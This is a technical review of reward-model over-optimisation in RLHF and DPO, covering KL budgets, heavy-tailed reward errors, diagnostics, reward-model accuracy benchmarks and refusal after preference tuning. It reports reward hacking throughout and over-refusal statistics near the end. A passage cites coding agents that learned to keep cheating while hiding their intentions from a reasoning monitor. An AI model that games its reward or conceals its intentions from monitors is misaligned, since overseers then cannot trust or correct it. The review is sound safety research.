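### What the KL penalty changed

The KL penalty is meant to prevent over-optimisation, so Gao and colleagues also varied its strength. A stronger penalty gave a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve gold reward. Runs with and without the penalty followed the same gold curve, and the penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on it. Stopping an unpenalised run at that point would have given the same gold reward.

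A KL penalty can still help keep a policy from moving past the peak in gold reward. But it doesn't improve the trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence, and in these runs it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, making the proxy curve more misleading. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the growth of the KL divergence, even in runs with no explicit penalty.

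Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach the same gold reward, and it also used more before quality declined. A KL limit found with best-of-$n$ sampling therefore can't be transferred to a PPO run. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

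The gold standard in these experiments was also a reward model, and reward models tend to share errors, so human judgements of quality could start to fall earlier than the gold scores.

### The same curve without a reward model

Models trained with DPO can over-optimise too, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three losses (DPO, IPO and the hinge loss SLiC), with seven values of β for each. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

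Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Most 6.9B runs with weak KL constraints did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL divergence continued to grow. Repeated passes over the same pairs can't be the cause, because the decline began within the first pass. The 1B model over-optimised almost immediately. The 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

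The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-$n$ sampling, fitted about equally well. The results support a rise and fall in quality, but they don't establish which equation describes it.

Length was a likely cause of the decline, since DPO often makes responses longer. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8B model. This changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have become worse. At low KL divergences, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one. Length was therefore not the only feature the models exploited, although the smallest model relied on it most.

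Within each model size, neither implicit reward accuracy nor training loss, both standard DPO metrics, had a clear relationship with win rate. The likelihood of the chosen responses was more informative. As the average chosen reward on held-out pairs fell below zero, win rates first improved and then declined, so a falling chosen reward can accompany either change. This pattern fits earlier evidence from Shi and colleagues that intermediate likelihoods work best.

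Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses missing from the preference data. They trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, and all three losses moved substantial probability to other sequences. The log of an offline DPO run would not show this shift, because it covers only the dataset's responses.

### How the safe KL budget depends on data

Reward models fitted to more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in September 2026 from a simplified model of the problem. It treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, $M$ is the number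 of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. The expected gain in gold reward then satisfies

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Each term in the minimum is a separate limit. Raising the average of a normal distribution by $\delta$ requires a divergence of at least $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, so a divergence of $K$ allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt, and the best of $N$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, the data can't support any further gain.

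The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If $p$ is 0.01, the limit is 5.3 nats for 10,000 comparisons, 7.6 for 100,000 and 9.9 for a million. Ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 nats to the limit, and moving from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by just 20%.

An engineer can't use these figures directly because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order, but the data term in this guarantee is only about half as large. The theory is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing one from scratch.

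It also explains why further optimisation stops helping, but not why it does harm. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons, and optimising it harder never lowers the expected gold reward. Real reward models are less accurate, and the size of their errors determines how steeply gold reward declines.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They fitted the proxies to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two logarithmic forms apart, but $\sqrt{\log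 M}$ fitted better for the larger proxies.

These experiments are good evidence that extra comparisons have sharply diminishing returns. They are weaker evidence about the KL budget, because they tested how high the peak was rather than the KL at which it occurred. They also involved only selecting or reweighting samples from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently, so its safe budget could be quite different.

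### When a small KL divergence is not enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a case where even a tiny KL budget gives no protection. They write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and show that the outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

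Suppose that under the reference model, the probability of a proxy reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is a heavy tail. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the average proxy reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.15 nats. If the policy instead writes responses that score above 100,000, once in every 10,000 attempts, the gain is similar and the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. If the high scores are errors, average quality hardly changes in either case.

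When the reward has a light tail, this strategy requires a large KL divergence from the reference. If the probability of a reward above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, each of the two changes would require about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed reward, but not that training would find them. More reassuringly, they also prove that if the gold reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the KL penalty can raise the gold reward arbitrarily high.

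One study tested two open reward models to see whether their scores had light or heavy tails. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat were roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. On random tokens, the scores of a smaller Pythia-based model were also roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. The study then searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

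The heavy-tailed case therefore looks unlikely for these models. However, the search covered only a tiny share of possible sequences, and a policy under training might search better. The test also measured the tail of the total reward, and Kwa and colleagues infer the tail of the error from it.

The assumption that errors are independent of quality is harder to defend. Light tails and independence together would rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on quality. Such dependence can be harmful even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. For example, a reward model might score excellent and terrible responses exactly but make large random errors, averaging zero, on middling ones. Its highest scores would then go to middling responses whose errors happened to be large and positive.

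### Outliers and held-out rewards

KL divergence and proxy reward can both look normal while quality falls, so researchers have proposed additional diagnostics. Some look for responses that are unusual in the reward model's internal representation. *InfoRM* (2024) clusters the policy's responses, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the SFT model, and sums these distances, weighted by cluster size. A sudden jump in the total would be a signal to stop training.

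Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They measure each response's distance from the average SFT response, scaled by how much SFT responses vary in that direction. A shift of 2 units counts as 4 where the standard deviation is 0.5 and as 1 where it is 2. The test flags a response if fewer than 1% of SFT responses should lie that far out. The index is the share of the policy's responses that the test flags.

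Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were consistently outliers, while the policy's other responses stayed close to the SFT model's responses. But GPT-4 looked for known patterns, so the result provides little evidence about new kinds of exploitation. Miao and colleagues found this separation only in a reward model trained to discard information irrelevant to preferences, not in standard ones, so an engineer can't simply add the index to an existing run.

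Another approach compares rewards on training prompts and held-out prompts. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) trained three models on school mathematics with a reward for correct answers. They measured progress along each reward curve as the fraction of the way from its starting value to its fitted plateau. With four responses per prompt, held-out progress lagged behind training progress for two of the models. With 16 responses, the curves moved closer together.

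Measuring progress this way hides the size of the gap. If training accuracy rises from 20% to 90% and held-out accuracy from 20% to only 50%, both curves still go from 0 to 1. The plateau is also hard to estimate. With four responses per prompt, the fitted curves explained only 55% to 69% of the variation in most of the held-out results, so the lag is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues also report the ratio of the two curves' rates of improvement, but it becomes meaningless once the training reward levels off.

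Measuring reward on held-out prompts can show that the policy has memorised its training prompts, but it can miss errors in a learned reward model. If the reward model overrates long answers, it will overrate them on held-out prompts too, and reward will rise on both sets. Detecting this error requires scoring the answers with a different judge.

### A diagnostic that shared features with the proxy

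An October 2026 experiment on legal questions shows that a purpose-built diagnostic can fail. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B with a deliberately poor proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length but not correct answers. The average proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

The model had mostly stopped giving an answer. The share of responses with a properly formatted one dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. Training rewarded length, so responses grew until they hit this limit, which may have cut off the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't separate this explanation from the possibility that the model learned not to commit to an answer.

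The "Confidence Theater Score" was designed to detect responses that merely look lawyerly. It ran from 0 to 1 and used the same three features as the proxy, with length dominating. The score rose early on, from 0.89 to 0.94, as accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. But it had started high, and by the end nearly every response scored close to 0.99, so it could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training never optimised the score directly, but saturated it by optimising the features it shared with the proxy.

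Their other diagnostics had different weaknesses:

- A check on the form of citations passed all 12 case names extracted from the trained model's responses to the smaller set. It couldn't tell whether the cases existed.
- A correctness score gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. From the accuracy and format figures, its average fell only from about 0.10 to 0.04, because a model that guesses and a model that doesn't answer both score near zero.
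- The logged KL divergence was only 0.007 when accuracy on the smaller set had reached 33%. If that is a per-token average, a 150-token response would total about 1 nat, well below the peaks in the earlier worked examples.

The experiment used one model, one seed and a proxy that nobody would choose for a real product, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. The problem of shared features extends beyond this experiment, because human preferences and learned reward models both often favour length and confident style.

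An independent diagnostic may not stay informative. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a diagnostic comes under optimisation pressure once engineers use it to stop runs or penalise responses. In an experiment they cite, a monitor that read coding agents' written reasoning was effective at catching cheating, but when training penalised what it found, the agents could learn to keep cheating while hiding their intentions. Miao and colleagues also use their distance measure as a training penalty. Because the penalty pushes that distance down, a low outlier count in such a run is weaker evidence of quality.

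An engineer can reduce this risk by keeping one set of prompts and one judge out of both training and checkpoint selection. Logging simple measures of the intended behaviour also helps. In the legal experiment, response lengths approaching 256 tokens and a falling share of usable answers would have revealed the failure without a special index.

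## Reward-model accuracy and the quality of the tuned model

Over-optimisation occurs because a reward model overrates some responses, so engineers look for an accurate reward model before starting a reinforcement-learning run. They usually measure accuracy as the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. A DPO log reports the same pairwise accuracy, but here the scores come from a separate model that stays fixed while the policy changes.

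### Which pairs the reward model ranks

Most reward-model benchmarks use a fixed set of response pairs written by many models, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores the policy's own responses. Two responses from the same policy are often similar in quality, which makes them harder to rank. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs sampled from the policy it was about to train.

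Disagreement among annotators also limits accuracy. If the InstructGPT contractors' 73% agreement rate applied equally to every pair, an annotator would side with the majority 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Even a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would score only 84% against individual labels. If annotators share a bias, such as a taste for flattery, a reward model that learns the bias will match more of their labels.

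### The argument for accuracy

Suppose a reward model's score is the gold reward plus a random error that has nothing to do with the response. Accuracy then determines how much the score is worth. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derived the relationship for normally distributed rewards and errors. If $s$ is the share of any gain in proxy reward that is also a gain in gold reward, their result simplifies to

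$$s = \sin^2\big(180^\circ \times (\text{accuracy} - 0.5)\big)$$

At 60% accuracy, about 10% of the gain is real. At 75% accuracy, half of it is, and at 90% accuracy, about 90%. If this described real reward models, engineers could simply pick the most accurate one. To apply it to a training run, though, they have to assume that:

- the test pairs resemble the responses the policy will write during training
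- the errors are random, so the policy can't find a type of response that the reward model consistently overrates
- only the order of the scores affects training, and not the distance between them
- a reward model that works well for one policy works well for others.

Each of these assumptions can fail.

### Experiments that varied accuracy

Wen and colleagues fitted ten reward models to the same data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold standard while the other nine acted as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers then optimised Llama 3 8B Instruct against each model, using best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO without a KL penalty. They measured how much of the possible improvement each proxy delivered:

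$$\text{share delivered} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold reward and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. For example, if the starting policy averages 1, and optimising the gold reward raises that average to 3 while optimising the proxy raises it to 2, the proxy produces half the improvement that the gold reward does.

More accurate proxy reward models tended to yield more gold reward, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies with similar accuracy could give different results. Heavy optimisation caused almost no decline in gold reward when one model served as the gold standard, but nearly every proxy led to a decline when another did. Purely random errors would not produce such a decline.

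Testing the reward models on responses from the policy itself didn't reliably help. It raised the correlation between accuracy and the tuned model's results from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-$n$. The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a top-ranked response with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, where it becomes important to tell good from very good. Matching the type of prompt didn't help with PPO, where accuracy on safety prompts predicted results on chat prompts better than accuracy on chat prompts did (0.61 against 0.35).

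These conditions favoured accuracy as a guide to choosing a reward model. The ten reward models came from the same 8-billion-parameter model and differed mainly in the amount of random noise in their labels. Reward models from different developers also differ in their systematic biases, so accuracy could be a worse guide when choosing among them. The gold standard was also always another reward model from the same set rather than a human judge.

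Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that reward models of moderate accuracy produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of small language models, to answer ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, and the researchers varied their accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps. Moderate accuracy produced the best policies on all three criteria.

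The judges in this experiment were too inaccurate to establish a paradox. They were themselves reward models, with accuracies of 70% for relevance, 78% for factuality and 71% for completeness. The best reward models used in training reached 69%, 77% and 70%, so the judges were hardly better than the models whose effects they were measuring. A lower score could therefore have reflected a worse policy or a judge's error. The experiment also covered only one dataset and one reward-model architecture. By contrast, *Elephant in the Room*, also from 2024, cleaned a widely used preference dataset, compared a broad range of reward models on it, and reported that better reward models gave better-aligned policies.

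### Accurate scores that are too close together

One detail in the T5 experiments suggests why a less accurate reward model might sometimes be the better choice. For relevance and completeness, though not for factuality, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate one. Razin and colleagues developed a theory of why this matters. Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher, while reinforcement learning also uses the distance between them. They measure that distance by the reward variance, which for a given prompt is

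$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy. Responses that the policy almost never generates barely affect it.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and two reward models score them on the same scale from 0 to 1:

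| | Policy's probability | Accurate reward model | Inaccurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good response | 0.300 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mediocre response | 0.699 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Terrible response | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy on the three pairs | | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | | 0.001 | 0.210 |

The inaccurate model wrongly puts the terrible response above the mediocre one. If the policy has one adjustable score per response, which softmax turns into probabilities, the gradient for each score is

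$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the policy. For the good response, the gradient is 0.3 × (1 − 0.985) = 0.0045 with the accurate model and 0.3 × (1 − 0.3005) = 0.21 with the inaccurate one. One step of size 1 raises the probability of the good response from 30% to 30.2% with the accurate model and to 39.5% with the inaccurate one. The accurate model would need nearly 50 steps to get that far.

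With a KL penalty, more training steps may not make up for a small gap in reward. In DPO's derivation, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. If the policy in the table is also the reference model and β is 0.1, the accurate model's gap of 0.02 between the good and mediocre responses would raise the good response only to 34%, however long training lasted. The inaccurate model would raise it to over 99.9%. Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 would solve the problem on this prompt, but it would also make the updates 50 times larger on prompts where the scores were already far apart.

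Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. This bound applies to ordinary language models. For the simplified kind of policy in the example, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

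They tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B, with the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. They fitted five reward models to different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs sampled from the policy. They made a sixth by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five mixtures and both versions of the gold reward.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
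|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All pairs from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the compressed scores raised gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of these proxies did better than training with the uncompressed gold reward. This advantage didn't always last, because with longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall.

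After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own pairs, and −0.51 with its accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. The five fitted to preference pairs rank in the same order on variance as on accuracy on the policy's own responses, so their results can't show which of the two properties helped. Only the compressed gold reward separates them, and the researchers built it for that purpose. The experiment therefore shows that low variance can cancel the benefit of a perfect ranking, but not how often this happens with ordinary reward models. The accuracy figures are a clearer warning about benchmarks, since the model that did best on UltraFeedback pairs was the worst of the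 five at ranking the policy's own responses.

Later work has found low variance in other reward designs. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) scored groups of 16 responses against several criteria and found that combining them into a single score gave the lowest variance. *ReDit* (2025) reports faster training after adding random noise to accurate rewards that took only a few distinct values.

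High variance alone isn't enough, though. Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65 to 91. The lowest-scoring model had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, it didn't produce larger gains in gold reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, because a reward model can give widely spaced scores to one policy's typical responses and similar scores to another's.

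### A 19-point range with almost the same result

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains the most extensive comparison of benchmark scores and tuned policies. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, mathematics, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25%. A reward model that ranked 90% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would score only about 73% on these prompts, because it would have to rank all three pairs correctly.

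Benchmark scores predicted best-of-$n$ results well. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven tasks.

Malik and colleagues then trained the same SFT model with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged the results on nine tasks. The SFT model started at 54.1, and a DPO version of it scored 60.3. The table gives some of their results. The best-of-16 and PPO columns cover different tasks, so scores should only be compared within a column.

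| Reward model's starting point and data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same model family and prompts as the policy** | | | |
| Tülu 3 RL, Tülu and Skywork data | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Tülu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Tülu data | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Tülu data, three epochs | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| **Deliberately poor, with flipped labels** | | | |
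| Tülu 3 SFT | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| **Different model family or prompts** | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tülu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

Nine reward models shared the policy's model family and had been trained on the kind of prompts used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the PPO results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 13 points below the top one. Across the nine, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.26, which is effectively no relationship given so few models and such small differences.

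The researchers tried several training settings and reported the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model, which may have hidden some differences between the reward models. If a less accurate reward model causes over-optimisation sooner, this selection would largely remove the effect from the results. The results therefore suggest that a mediocre reward model can support a good policy when someone evaluates the checkpoints on real tasks, but they don't show that letting such a run continue unchecked is equally safe.

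A mismatch between the reward model and the policy mattered much more than the benchmark score. The reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest of the 17 on the benchmark, but PPO with it reached only 54.5, hardly better than the starting policy. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Reward models from the policy's model family also did worse if they were trained only on the Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those in the PPO run. Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks, including the original RewardBench.

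The mismatched Llama model also had the top best-of-16 results in the table, choosing among responses from the same SFT model that PPO started with, so it was good at picking the best of the policy's initial responses. It may have misjudged the responses that the policy learned to write later, or separated typical responses too little to give a useful gradient. The benchmark scores and PPO results don't show which explanation is right. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

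### Correct rankings for the wrong reasons

Reward models can also get the same number of pairs right while relying on different features. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in generative reward models, which write out a justification before choosing a response. It compared two with almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for example) and used each to train a Qwen3 8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy improved on outside benchmarks while the other collapsed.

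The two reward models differed far more in their justifications than in their accuracy. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether each justification identified the main reason given in a reference judgement. In one of their examples, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but justifies the choice by the reply's bullet points. On HelpSteer3, the reward model behind the collapse gave faulty justifications for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other. A policy trained with a reward model that rewards bullet points can learn to write more of them without becoming more sympathetic.

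Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the tuned policy, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score that also required a sound justification correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The gap between these correlations is probably smaller for reward models in general. The study covered few models, and their HelpSteer3 accuracies all fell between about 73% and 76%, so differences in accuracy could explain little of the variation in policy quality. Some of the models had also been trained with the study's own method, which rewards sound justifications. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference judgements and checked the justifications against them.

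An average benchmark score can hide even a reversed preference. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a leading reward model to prefer harmful advice over sound advice, and its overall RewardBench 2 score fell by only about 5 points.

### Personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify which response suits a particular person, whereas general benchmarks are built on the assumption that one response is better for everyone. The researchers collected 2,830 questions from users with known requirements and had a language model write two answers to each, one that met the requirements and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the second about 1.5.

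The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. Most of the reward models were given only the question and the two answers, with no information about the user. They still beat chance, partly because the rejected answers were slightly worse in general. In the society and culture category, for example, raters scored the rejected answers 4.3 for helpfulness and the chosen ones nearly 5. Adding the user's history usually made the reward models less accurate, because they had not been trained to use it.

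Ma and colleagues also used six reward models to select responses from a Qwen 2.5 policy with 0.5 billion parameters, and then to tune it. A larger Qwen model judged the results against each user's requirements. The reward models' ranking on the new benchmark correlated at 0.26 with their ranking by best-of-16 results and at 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Two older benchmarks of personal preferences had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

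The evidence is too thin to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. They also cite a score of 0.93 on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, but high values are easy to get on that measure. The older benchmarks scored 0.66 and 0.70 on it despite their near-zero correlations. Narrow confidence intervals on each model's accuracy don't make up for the small number of models compared.

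Better labels may be hard to obtain in this area. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models directly on human ratings of personalised responses, but the models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. The trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and none was the user the response was written for.

### Selecting responses and rejecting reward models

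Accuracy is most useful for best-of-$n$ selection, where only the order of the scores matters. A reward model that ranks every response correctly always picks the best of the $n$, even if the scores are very close. Selection also doesn't train the model, so there is no gradient to weaken and the model can't gradually shift towards responses that the reward model overrates. The test prompts should still resemble the intended use. *PRMB* (2026) found that a benchmark made for counselling dialogues predicted best-of-$n$ results in counselling slightly better than RewardBench 2 did, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.63. The paper measured those results by similarity to a counsellor's reference response.

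Low accuracy is also a good reason to reject a reward model before reinforcement learning. The three deliberately poor models in the Tülu experiment led to clearly worse policies, and the worst cut the average from 54.1 to 38.0. Among models that pass this check, accuracy can still affect how far the policy has to move from its starting point. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

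To choose between the remaining candidates, an engineer can sample several responses to each training prompt from the starting policy and score them with every candidate. After putting the scores on a common scale, the engineer can compare the candidates' reward variances. A reward model with almost no variance on most prompts is likely to train the policy slowly. People or a trusted judge can also label some of the response pairs to estimate each candidate's accuracy on the policy's own text. These checks cover only the starting policy, and the mismatched Llama model would have done well on a best-of-16 trial. To test the reward models on text that the policy has learned to write, the engineer can do a short reinforcement-learning run with each finalist and have the responses evaluated independently.

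## Refusal after preference tuning

Engineers usually measure refusal as the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that declined every request would have a refusal rate of 100%, so engineers also need to look at over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) measured both rates for five models on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless Arabic prompts. When they fine-tuned the models only on refusals, the refusal rate levelled off within a few steps. Over-refusal passed 80% within 10 steps for three models and within 30 for the other two.

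Neither rate measures how good a refusal is. A good refusal declines clearly, in language the user understands, and doesn't supply part of what it declined. Human annotators in the same study found 44 responses to harmful prompts that weren't effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with some compliance, six were confused or irrelevant, and four redirected the user to something safe. A ten-point fall in the refusal rate therefore doesn't imply a ten-point rise in harmful responses.

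The rates also depend on how researchers detect refusals. In the Arabic study, two human annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether a response was a refusal, and the automatic judge matched their final labels about as often. Menezes and colleagues checked six responses that their software had counted as failures to refuse and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure.

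A DPO log contains none of these quantities. At best, an engineer can hope that the logged curves move when refusal does.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusal

Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts, but both refused less often afterwards. They took 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, set aside 15% for testing, and had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each write two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers always ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a small reward model to break ties.

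After one pass of DPO with a β of 0.1, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The data never ranked a non-refusal above a refusal, so the labels don't explain the drop.

The problem came from preference pairs in which both the chosen and rejected responses were refusals. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so this happened for more than 70% of them. Two refusals often open with the same words, such as "I cannot". The shared opening cancels out of the margin, so the loss does not directly train the decision to refuse. It acts on the wording after the opening, and any change in how often the model refuses is a side effect. Here that side effect was catastrophic displacement, in which probability moved from refusals to harmful answers.

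The loss gave no warning, since Razin and colleagues had picked learning rates at which it fell. The chosen log-likelihood looks like a better signal at first, because it dropped by 59.2 nats for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. But they also trained the models in three other ways, and the comparison is less encouraging:

| Training | Change in chosen log-likelihood, Gemma | Change in chosen log-likelihood, Llama | Refusal rate |
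|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an added SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering the preference pairs by CHES, the hidden-state similarity score that predicts displacement, raised refusal more than adding the SFT term did, even though the chosen responses lost a lot of likelihood. The filter tended to keep pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, so probability lost by a particular refusal could move to other refusals. An engineer who selected the run with the rising chosen reward would therefore have selected the one that refused less.

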